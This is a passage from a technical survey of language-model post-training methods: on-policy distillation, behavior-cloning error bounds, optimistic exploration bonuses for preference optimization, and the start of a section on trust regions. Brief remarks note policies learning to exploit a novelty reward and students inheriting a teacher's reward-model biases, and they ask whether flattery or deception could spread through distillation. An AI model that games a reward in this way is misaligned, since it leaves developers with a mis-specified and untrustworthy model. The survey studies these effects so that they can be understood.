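| 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 1,136 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 9,001 |

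At 500 steps, the copying bound is half the highest possible cost. Beyond 1,000 steps, it exceeds that maximum and is no longer informative, although the danger remains. The comparison somewhat favors DAgger, because an error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach on the learner's own situations, which are more varied than the expert's.

### A teacher for every token

A language model's answer has the same structure, since each token depends on the ones before it. In ordinary distillation, a student model trains on text that a teacher model generated. When the student later generates its own text, an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike any the teacher would have produced.

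Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated this as imitation with an expert who is available for questions, and cited DAgger as their model. In their method, generalized knowledge distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer. Training then reduces the divergence $D$ between the two models' probabilities. The full loss mixes fixed texts with the student's own:

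$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}\big[D(y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[D(y)\big].$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ uses only the student's answers. Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't keep the answers from earlier rounds.

Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 to 800 million. Training the students on their own answers gave, on average across student sizes, 2.1 times the improvement of the older distillation methods on summaries, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic problems.

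Later recipes mostly use the reverse KL divergence, which gives each token $y_t$ that the student writes after the text $s_t$ a score of

$$a_t = \log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi(y_t\mid s_t).$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the score is +0.47. The method keeps the KL penalty from RLHF but replaces the reference policy with the teacher and drops the reward. Thinking Machines, an AI company, wrote in its October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* that developers who already have reinforcement learning code with a KL penalty can switch to distillation by changing one line. It also named DAgger as an inspiration.

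### What recent developers report

The post reproduces figures from the 2025 technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Both methods started from a model that had already learned from teacher-written text.

| | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (%) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions (%) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
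| GPU hours | not reported | 17,920 | 1,800 |

In its replication, Thinking Machines raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the same mathematics test from 60% to 70%. It estimated that more training on teacher-written text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, but it extrapolated that figure from a trend rather than measuring it. In another experiment, it trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps and then distilled the trained model into the original one. The original model matched the trained one in fewer than 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less compute.

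These comparisons leave out the compute needed to train the teacher. In the last experiment, the teacher had to go through 70 steps of reinforcement learning before a student could copy it. Distillation saves compute for a developer who already has a good teacher or wants to train several students from one.

In 2026 developers began using on-policy distillation to combine several versions of one model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes a model that lost some abilities during successive stages of reinforcement learning. The developers chose three earlier checkpoints as teachers, for mathematics, human preferences and a mixture of other tasks, and sent each prompt to the matching teacher. After 52 steps of distillation, the student scored 85.5 on the hard prompts of a chat benchmark and 71.0 on creative writing. RLHF from the same starting point reached 80.7 and 71.2 after 160 steps.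 On mathematics, distillation reached 92.0 after 30 steps and reinforcement learning reached 91.0 after 25.

Xiaomi used this multi-teacher form on a 309-billion-parameter model (*MOPD*, 2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines twelve specialist models into one, and *Motif 3* (2026) combines seven. In both, imitation is the only objective at this stage. The Motif developers switched off the programs that check answers, so a correct answer is rewarded only if the teacher assigns its tokens high probability.

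### When the teacher is lost too

DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in any situation the learner reaches. This requirement is easier to meet with language models than with the robots DAgger was meant for. Asking a human driver is slow and awkward, but a teacher model can evaluate every position in a student's answer in a single pass.

The theory also assumes that the expert knows how to recover from the learner's mistakes, and the evidence for this is less favourable. *O²PD* (2026) tested a student that solved 73.8% of a set of mathematics problems and a teacher that solved 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell when it had to continue from the student's partial solutions, and fell further as these got longer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked decline when the student's attempt was heading for a wrong answer, which is when the student most needs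 correction.

A teacher's probabilities are also predictions of how a text will continue, so they don't always indicate what the student should write. In an example from Thinking Machines, a puzzle asks how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as plain arithmetic. The teacher gives low probabilities to the phrases where the reasoning goes wrong, but it doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding text.

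Developers can respond by relying less on the later parts of an answer. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained only on the beginnings of the student's answers and matched full distillation with 2 to 47 times less training compute. Another option, from *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), is to train the teacher before distillation to finish the student's partial solutions.

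Choosing a teacher similar to the student also helps. When the MOPD developers replaced their own mathematics teacher with a stronger model that had a different training history, training became unstable, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps. So an expert's skill is not enough, because the bound depends on how well the expert handles the learner's mistakes, which benchmark scores don't measure.

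### Is plain copying really quadratic?

A more basic challenge came from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They studied the loss that language models normally use, which makes the expert's complete runs as probable as possible. Let $n$ be the number of runs, $R$ the highest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the student can represent. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the copier falls short by at most

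$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the task, except through $R$ when every step earns a reward. The proof uses the chance that a run contains any disagreement, instead of counting errors step by step. Until the first disagreement, the copier's run and the expert's are identical, so the chance of ever disagreeing is the same whichever of them is acting. If the data bring that chance down to 1%, the copier loses at most 1% of $R$, or 5 points on a task with 500 steps worth one point each. The bounds in the table instead assume a fixed error rate per step, so longer tasks are more likely to contain a mistake.

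Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction can't improve on this in general. Their result requires a student that can represent the expert exactly and that uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Real teachers choose tokens partly at random, which slows learning. With such teachers, the number of runs needed can grow with the square of the run length if every step earns a reward, but this is also true for interactive learners.

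In many reasoning tasks, a solution earns a single point at the end, so a mistake can lose at most that point. Even the older analysis then limits the imitator's loss to $T\varepsilon$, which is linear in the sequence length $T$ rather than quadratic. Yet some papers still use the quadratic argument. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for instance, gives it as a reason for on-policy training.

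### Other reasons why it might help

The student's limited capacity may be a bigger problem than compounding error. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) made sure that the student could represent the teacher by training a model with reinforcement learning and using the result to teach a fresh copy of the original. On a number puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, the student fine-tuned on the teacher's answers matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the answers came from a much stronger model, fine-tuning fell well short.

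Their explanation applies even to a task with a single step. A strong teacher may usually solve a problem too directly for the student to reproduce, and only rarely write out the slower solution that the student could learn, so a dataset of its answers would contain few useful examples. If the student writes the slower solution itself, the teacher can still score it, but this works only if the teacher's scores favour correct answers among those the student can give. Compounding error may also return in this setting, since *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that errors can grow with sequence length when the student can't represent its teacher.

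*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes behavior cloning's failures to noise in the teacher. Suppose the teacher slips at random on 1% of its tokens, and the goal is to match what it would do without slips. Only about one run in 150 has no slips at 500 tokens, and one in 540 million at 2,000. The paper proves that learning from recorded runs can require data that grows exponentially with length, while an interactive learner needs only polynomially many queries. The general proof assumes that the learner knows what the noise looks like. The noise in the experiments was heavy, with a 20% error rate in one task and, in the other, a teacher sampling at a temperature of 4, which is far more random than normal use.

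The capacity explanation fits the Qwen3 results, where large models taught small ones. It fits the 2026 recipes less well. Their teachers are usually checkpoints of the same model, so fine-tuning on the teachers' answers might work just as well. Those reports mostly show an advantage over reinforcement learning, which gives one score per answer, while distillation gives one per token. However, Thinking Machines found that fine-tuning a model on its own sampled answers made it worse at following instructions, a problem that on-policy distillation avoids.

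The rationale therefore carries over only partly. Developers took the idea from the theory, and the teacher does correct the student in the situations the student reaches. But the predicted improvement from quadratic to linear error growth probably explains little of the benefit, and it is doubtful that the teacher can recover from the answers that go most wrong.

### What the student inherits

Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL objective "unhackable" because a low divergence always corresponds to behaviour the teacher would probably produce. The student can't score well by behaving unlike the teacher, but the objective doesn't correct any difference between the teacher's behaviour and what people want.

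If an RLHF-trained teacher has fully optimized its objective, then matching it in reverse KL is equivalent to maximizing the original reward minus the original penalty, by the identity in Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account of RLHF. If the reward model overrated long lists, the student learns to write long lists, even though its own training used no reward model.

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how faults pass from teacher to student. They trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their answers, a mistake the students initially almost never made. After 42 steps of training on the students' own answers, the forward KL divergence had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while the reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05.

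The difference arises because, under reverse KL, the push toward a token is proportional to the student's own probability of writing it. If the student makes the mistake 0.07% of the time and the teacher makes it 20% of the time, the initial push toward the mistake is about 0.008 under reverse KL and 0.4 under forward KL. But both losses are lowest when the student matches the teacher, so reverse KL only delays learning the mistake. In runs five times as long, three of eight students from one model family learned it. Students that already made the mistake in about 0.1% of their answers learned it within the original 42 steps.

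Testing can miss such a fault. In one model family, it appeared only when the student sampled normally, not when it always chose its most likely token, so Li and colleagues recommend checking sampled answers too. The faults they studied were simple errors in lists and database queries, and it isn't clear that flattery or deception would spread in the same way. A habit that affects many common word choices might spread faster, since the student would already make some of those choices often.

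Several teachers can also disagree. Di, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* that forward KL leads to the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities, and reverse KL to a rescaled geometric average. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one teacher gives the right answer a probability of 90% while another gives it 0.1%. The ordinary average is 45%, but the rescaled geometric average is only 9%, so under reverse KL one badly mistaken teacher can nearly rule out the right answer. In the same way, one cautious teacher could suppress a dangerous answer that the others allow.

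Most recipes avoid such conflicts by sending each prompt to a single teacher, but then no teacher preserves behaviour outside the specialists' subjects. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that distillation toward new teachers can erode what a student already knows. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA addressed this by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher wherever no specialist applied. The same method can preserve a safety behaviour if the earlier checkpoint had it and the training prompts elicit it.

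## Optimism and exploration bonuses

On-policy training collects judgements on the answers that the current policy tends to give. If the policy almost never gives the best answer to a prompt, training can go on for a long time without testing that answer. Optimism addresses this problem by having the learner choose options by their highest plausible value given the data, so it tries options with little data. The learner uses the same margins of error as in pessimism, but adds them to its estimates instead of subtracting them.

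### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

The standard optimistic rule is the upper confidence bound (UCB). After $t$ tries in total, of which $N(a)$ were of option $a$, the learner picks the option with the highest

$$\hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N(a)}}.$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Option A has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries, and option B has averaged 0.4 over 4. The learner adds a margin for uncertainty to each average, about 0.30 for A and 1.52 for B. A then scores 0.90 and B scores 1.92, so the learner tries B. If B keeps averaging 0.4, its score drops below A's after 34 more tries, and the learner goes back to A. If B is really the better option, those tries will probably reveal it. A pessimistic learner, which subtracts the margin instead of adding it, would stay with A.

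The proof mirrors the one for pessimism, except that $\hat a$ is now the option with the highest raised score. If the margins $\Gamma$ hold, then

$$\mu(a^*) \;\le\; \hat\mu(a^*) + \Gamma(a^*) \;\le\; \hat\mu(\hat a) + \Gamma(\hat a) \;\le\; \mu(\hat a) + 2\,\Gamma(\hat a).$$

The learner therefore loses at most twice the margin on the option it chose. It can lose a lot only on an option with a wide margin, and trying that option narrows the margin. With $m$ options and $T$ tries, the total loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{mT\log T}$, so the average loss per try shrinks toward zero. A learner with a fixed dataset can't narrow its margins, so it should subtract them from its estimates.

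Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses random draws instead of margins. For each option, the learner draws a value from the distribution that describes its current uncertainty, then picks the option with the highest draw. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, this rule picks B about 22% of the time at the start of the example and about 2% once B has averaged 0.4 over 38 tries. Theorists have proved similar guarantees for the two rules in simple settings. Thompson sampling is often easier to approximate with neural networks, because a developer can train an ensemble and pick one member at random.

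### When every answer is new

Both rules depend on trying the same option repeatedly. A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so nearly every possible answer has a count of zero and an equally wide margin, and the counts can't help choose what to try next. Counting partial answers doesn't help either. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* that no state repeats within an answer, because each state contains all the text so far.

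To use optimism, developers need a way to generalize from one answer to others. They can describe answers by features, group them by their final result, or use the policy's own implicit reward, as the best-known method for preference training does.

### Exploratory preference optimization

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) first showed how badly online DPO can explore. Suppose a prompt has two answers, and the reference policy gives the better one only once in a million samples. If that answer's reward is one point higher and $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy multiplies its odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and gives it 99.8% of the time. But online DPO would need to sample about half a million pairs for that answer to appear once.

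In the formal version, online DPO can stay at least 1/8 of a point below the optimum for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, with one pair per round. That is 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$, about 134,000 at 0.01 and 36 billion at 0.005. Sampling afresh from the current policy doesn't prevent this, because the same answer is missing from the samples each time.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to online DPO. Each round has three steps:

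1. Sample one answer from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy.
2. Have a judge compare them, and add the result to the dataset.
3. Fit the next policy by minimizing

$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi),$$

where the sum covers the reference answers from all rounds so far. The first term makes these answers less likely. With the opposite sign, it would be the supervised loss that Liu and colleagues derived from pessimism.

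To see why the term is optimistic, rearrange DPO's identity:

$$\beta\log Z(x) \;=\; r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The left side is the highest penalized reward any policy could achieve on the prompt. Suppose a reference answer has a reward of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$. A policy that leaves this answer's probability unchanged is optimal only if that maximum is also 0.5. If the policy instead makes the answer a thousand times rarer, it is optimal only if the maximum is about 1.19, which requires some other answers to have much higher rewards. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favours those that imply the highest rewards for undiscovered answers.

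This resembles the flaw that lets offline DPO shift probability to answers outside its data. XPO encourages such shifts, but the policy then produces the new answers and the judge compares them. If they are poor, the DPO loss lowers their probability again.

Leaving out logarithmic factors in the number of rounds, Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds XPO's shortfall in penalized reward is at most about

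$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}}, \qquad C_{\text{cov}} = \min_\mu\,\max_{\pi,\,y}\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

As before, $R$ is the range of rewards, $V$ limits the policy's implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible data distribution $\mu$ covers every policy at once. In the two-answer example, an even split gives a coefficient of 2, whereas the reference policy's worst ratio is a million.

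The guarantee is less useful without such structure, because $C_{\text{cov}}$ would equal the number of possible answers if the model could represent a separate policy for each one. The theorem also bounds only the number of comparisons, not the computing time. The added term makes the training objective non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimize as $\beta$ shrinks. Exploration matters most when $\beta$ is small.

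The XPO experiments used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and ran for three rounds, with a large batch of pairs in each. A preference model was the judge.

| Score (%) | Starting model | Online DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

Xie and colleagues warn that chat benchmark results can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so chance could explain these gains. They also evaluated the final model from Dong and colleagues' open recipe, which explores crudely by sampling eight answers per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. That model performed about as well, scoring 31.7%, 23.1% and 78.6% on the three tests, but the recipe required four times as many generated answers.

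### A bonus that cancels itself

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), by Shicong Cen and colleagues, and self-exploring language models (SELM), by Shenao Zhang and colleagues, are closely related to XPO and were published at almost the same time. Both methods start from a reward function that fits the comparisons and also makes the highest achievable penalized reward as large as possible. This reverses the game in Liu and colleagues' theory, where an adversary chooses the reward to make the policy score badly.

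Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in this derivation. Under the usual KL penalty, the highest achievable value is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Replacing the reward with DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, gives

$$\beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;=\; \beta\log 1 \;=\; 0.$$

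The bonus is the same for every policy, so it can't encourage exploration. This is again because the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every reward raises the highest achievable value without changing the best policy.

The methods work in practice because their final losses differ from this derivation. SELM subtracts the average reward of reference answers, which fixes the zero point and leaves the same term as in XPO. VPO assumes a distribution of answers whose average reward is zero, then replaces that distribution with rejected answers, although their average reward needn't be zero.

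With some other divergences, the original bonus does harm by pulling the policy toward the reference policy. Under the forward KL divergence, the bonus becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$, which is highest when the two policies are equal. Maximizing it makes reference answers more likely, as the pessimistic supervised loss does. Li and colleagues prove that the bonus has this effect for a broad family of divergences.

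Their fix, the general exploratory bonus, requires a gradient that raises an answer's probability more strongly, or lowers it less strongly, if earlier policies rarely gave that answer. In practice, they use the reference policy to represent the earlier ones. Under the KL penalty, the bonuses $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\pi(y)]$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[1/\pi(y)]$ meet this condition, as do the terms that XPO, SELM and VPO use in practice.

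The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's after three rounds, with a reward model as the judge.

| Win rate (%) | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| General bonus, three versions | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 |

None of the three older bonuses improved on DPO for both models. In five repeated runs, the new bonus beat DPO by 2 to 3 points on Mistral and by 1 to 2 on Llama, with standard deviations of about one point. More of the answers had low probability under the reference policy, but the share of distinct two-word sequences hardly changed, from 27.0% to between 26.9% and 27.4%.

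The gains were larger where good answers were rare, as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues collected 12,000 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in two attempts, and trained the model on pairs of right and wrong solutions. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 57.8% with DPO to 64.6–65.8% on OlympiadBench, and from 23.2% to 28.2–29.5% on AIME 2025.

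Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected answers, to avoid making preferred answers less likely. The bonus then further penalizes answers that lost their comparisons, which could help without any exploration, so the cause of any improvement is harder to identify. Applying it to all the answers gave slightly lower win rates. The condition also treats rarity as a sign of uncertainty, so it doesn't distinguish an untested idea from a kind of answer that the judge has already rejected many times.

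### Measuring what the comparisons lack

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the earlier methods, theorists usually define the bonus as an average over answers from the current policy, but developers estimate it from stored comparisons, which may contain few such answers. If a few comparisons wrongly make a kind of answer look bad, the policy soon stops producing it, and the mistake can last for many rounds.

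Their method, DEPO, computes the uncertainty of each pair from the comparisons collected so far. For a pair of answers whose features differ by $\psi$, the bonus uses

$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^\top.$$

This is the margin from the linear theory of pessimism, added rather than subtracted. Suppose $\lambda = \gamma = 1$ and the data consist of 99 comparisons, each between answers that differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. The margin is 0.1 for another such pair and 1 for a pair that differs by one unit in the second feature alone. Exploration should therefore favour pairs that differ in the second feature.

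The features come from the last hidden layer of a frozen language model. DEPO averages them over an answer's tokens and compresses the result to 512 numbers. The theorem behind the method assumes the true reward is linear in known features, and its bound is tighter when the collected pairs vary in every direction of feature space.

The tests used the same type of Llama 3 model as XPO's tests had. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 36.1% for DPO, 38.2% for XPO, 40.1% for POPO (a 2025 exploration method) and 41.6% for DEPO, with reported errors of 0.6 to 0.7 points. On medium-difficulty coding problems, scored with unit tests, DEPO solved 18.8%, compared with 14.5% for DPO and 15.2% for XPO. On hard problems, the three methods were within a point of each other.

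Zhang and colleagues also measured how varied the comparisons were. The ten most common directions of feature space accounted for 69% of the variation in DPO's comparisons, 62% in XPO's and 59% in DEPO's, so the bonus did broaden the data. But the test doesn't show that wider margins went with larger reward errors. DEPO also rescales its margins to keep their typical size the same from round to round, whereas the margins in the theory shrink as comparisons accumulate.

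In another experiment, DEPO won 92.5% of comparisons when both answers came from the current policy, and 91.7% when one came from the previous policy and the other from the original model. This contradicts XPO's theory, since Xie and colleagues argue that drawing both answers from the current policy can stop XPO from exploring when $\beta$ is small. The DEPO paper suggests that the original model's answers made the comparisons too easy to be informative.

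### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can also use uncertainty to decide which pairs a judge should see, without changing the training loss. In Zhu and colleagues' four-answer example, all but one of the comparisons were between the same two answers. Comparing the other pair 100 times would reduce the chance of ranking it wrongly from 27% to less than one in 100,000.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues tested this with a version of Thompson sampling. They trained a reward model that could represent its uncertainty. For each prompt, they drew two plausible reward functions and sent the judge the answer each one scored highest. This method needed far fewer labels to reach a given quality than choosing pairs at random. They used the reward model only to choose among sampled answers and didn't update the language model.

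The savings may not carry over to online DPO, where *Random Is Hard to Beat* found little advantage over random choice. This may be because fresh answers from a changing policy already provide varied and relevant comparisons. Selection also can't help when none of the sampled answers is good.

### Exploration with checkable answers

When a language model is trained on mathematics, a program usually checks only the final answer, and many chains of reasoning lead to the same answer. Song, Kempe and Munos (*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, 2025) found that even a large number of attempts at a question produced fewer than 50 different answers on average. That is few enough to count, so they added a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ to the training signal for each attempt, where $N$ is the number of times its answer had appeared for that question.

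The exploration bonuses were meant to reverse a loss of variety. As the model's answers to questions it had solved became less varied, so did its attempts at unsolved questions. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning eventually solved fewer training questions than the original model did with the same number of attempts.

The table gives the percentage of test questions each model solved at the end of training, in one attempt and within 32 attempts, averaged over three seeds. Each model trained on either an easier or a harder set of problems.

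| Solved in 1, within 32 (%) | Llama, easier | Llama, harder | Qwen, easier | Qwen, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 21.5, 39.5 | 19.6, 36.2 | 38.1, 59.3 | 39.9, 58.0 |
| $1/\sqrt N$ | 23.3, 42.5 | 20.8, 38.8 | 37.2, 58.2 | 39.2, 58.0 |
| $1/\sqrt N$ minus the batch average | 23.3, 41.4 | 22.1, 37.2 | 38.7, 58.6 | 40.7, 60.3 |
| $1/\sqrt N$ minus a constant | 22.8, 41.7 | 24.2, 39.3 | 39.1, 57.8 | 41.9, 58.9 |
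| Penalty for repeats in a batch | 23.8, 42.6 | 22.7, 41.0 | 38.2, 61.0 | 41.2, 59.4 |

The plain UCB bonus helped the model solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues explain that the bonus is meant to compensate for noisy reward estimates, whereas here a program checks each answer and the reward has no noise. One wrong attempt is therefore enough to rule out an answer, and rewarding the model for returning to it may teach it bad reasoning.

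Subtracting a constant works better because it turns the bonus into a penalty for results that have appeared often. With a constant of 0.5, the penalty begins after four appearances. The separate penalty for repeats within a batch ignores past counts and only penalizes attempts that reach the same result as others in the current batch. It gave the highest success within 32 attempts in three of the four settings. These methods improve variety without estimating uncertainty about the reward.

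*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to count similar reasoning steps instead of final results. Each time the model reaches a state, the method flips a set of coins, scored +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the outcomes from the state's features. The best prediction is the average of all past flips for that state. After $n$ visits, the expected square of this average is $1/n$, so the network's squared output estimates the inverse of the count. Similar states give similar outputs, so the estimate can extend to text the model has never written.

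Across six mathematics benchmarks, the bonus raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, and from 42.2% to 44.9% with a refinement of GRPO. The share of problems solved within many attempts rose by about two percentage points on average. The largest gain, from 50% to 60% on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems because that test has only 30.

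In a separate test on writing database queries, the untrained model solved 94.6% of one benchmark's questions within 16 attempts. Training with GRPO cut this to 82.9%, and adding the bonus raised it to 85.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. On the first attempt, however, the trained model did better than the untrained one.

Novelty bonuses are also easy to exploit. The coin-flipping method needs filters that remove the bonus from meaningless repetition, unnecessary code and rare characters. When Wang and colleagues directly rewarded the number of distinct word sequences in an answer, the policy learned to exploit the reward. They instead penalized repetition and short wrong answers. This raised average scores on reasoning tests by 4.4%, but their method no longer estimates uncertainty.

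### Randomness, more attempts and the base model's limits

Developers more often explore by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, or by adding an entropy bonus. These methods add variety regardless of what the model has already learned. If a solution needs ten unusual steps, each with a probability of 5%, the model finds it about once in ten trillion attempts. Doubling every step's probability improves this to once in ten billion, which is still far too rare to be useful.

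Another option is to train the model to succeed at least once in several attempts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) credits each attempt with how much it improves on the best of $K-1$ others. With $K = 4$, if the model solves a question 10% of the time, a correct attempt receives an average credit of 0.73, the chance that the other three fail. If the model solves the question 90% of the time, the average credit is only 0.001. Training therefore does little to make the model more certain on questions it already solves most of the time.

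The method subtracts a baseline from this credit to reduce noise, and it needs no count, margin or measure of novelty. Compared with an earlier method for the same goal, it raised success within 256 attempts by 5.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4% for a 3-billion-parameter one. It also outperformed GRPO and an entropy-based method.

All these methods depend on what the starting model can produce. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Dylan Foster, Zakaria Mhammedi and Dhruv Rohatgi studied learners that can access the base model only by sampling from it. They proved that these learners can learn from few judgements without good coverage, but that poor coverage sets a lower limit on computing time. A bonus can identify which kind of answer would be informative, but if the base model gives such answers once in a trillion tries, the learner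 needs about a trillion samples to find one. The limit is the same whether the model is unable to give an answer or deliberately avoids giving it.

This is compatible with the guarantee for XPO, which assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a difficult objective and covers only the number of comparisons needed. Song and colleagues also saw signs of a limit when they trained a Llama model on 996 questions that the original model had failed in all 512 attempts. Their bonuses helped the model solve more of them, but test scores didn't meaningfully improve.

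### Who corrects an optimistic mistake?

Optimism is safe in the theory because testing an overrated option exposes the mistake. In most of the preference experiments, the judge was a reward model or a preference model, which tend to be least reliable on unusual answers. If the judge overrates an unusual answer, testing that answer only repeats the mistake, and optimism leads the policy to seek similar answers. Two of DEPO's evaluations couldn't have detected this, because they used the same model that had judged the training data. DEPO's gain on AlpacaEval, which uses a separate judge, is better evidence.

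A program that checks mathematics can correct an overestimate, but it leaves little uncertainty about the reward for UCB to resolve. The difficulty in mathematics is producing a correct answer. Bonuses for final results therefore lose the rationale for optimism, even where they improve accuracy. XPO's proof preserves that rationale, and DEPO preserves part of it, with a margin that responds to gaps in the comparisons and measurably broadens them. Both depend on a judge that remains accurate on answers unlike those it has seen, so developers who want to explore this way need to use some of their human labels on the most unusual answers the policy finds.

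## Trust regions, PPO and GRPO

A learner that gathers its own data also has to decide how much to change its policy based on one batch. The data come from the policy before the change, so they become less informative as the policy changes. In 2002 theorists proved that small enough changes are safe, and a series of later methods built on their theorem, leading to the clipped updates that dominate language model training today. Along the way, developers gave up most of the proof to make training faster and use less compute.

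### Why small changes are safe

Suppose a model always writes "He go". That sentence and "They goes" earn no reward, while "They go" and "He goes" each earn one point. The *advantage* of an action is how much more reward it brings than the current policy's average, if the model follows that policy afterwards. Here, changing either word alone has an advantage of 1.

If a new policy makes each change with probability $\alpha$, these advantages add up to a predicted gain of $2\alpha$. The true gain is $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, because making both changes is no better than making neither. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the predicted gain is 0.10 and the true gain is 0.095. At $\alpha = 1$, the predicted gain is 2 and the true gain is zero.

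Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, based their proof on an exact version of this sum, the performance difference lemma. For a task that ends, such as writing an answer, it reads

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $A_\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the advantage, under the old policy $\pi$, of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The average runs over situations that the new policy $\pi'$ reaches, but the data come from the old policy. In the example, the old policy never wrote "They", so its data contain nothing about what should follow that word. Averaging over the old policy's situations instead gives an estimate called the surrogate. It handles the first departure from the old policy correctly but not later ones, so its error shrinks with the square of the change.

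Their method, conservative policy iteration, mixes a small share $\alpha$ of a new policy into the old one. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the new policy's average advantage in the situations the old policy encounters, $R$ the highest reward per step, and $\gamma$ the discount factor per step. With $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$, the average reward per step rises by at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. For $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, the new policy makes only 0.025% of the choices, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

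The method has two other safeguards, which its successors dropped. Before each update, it estimates $\mathbb{A}$ from fresh samples and stops if the estimate is too small. It also starts from a wide range of states, because a policy can't improve in states it never reaches. In one of Kakade and Langford's examples, a learner acting at random in a 50-state chain needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal once.

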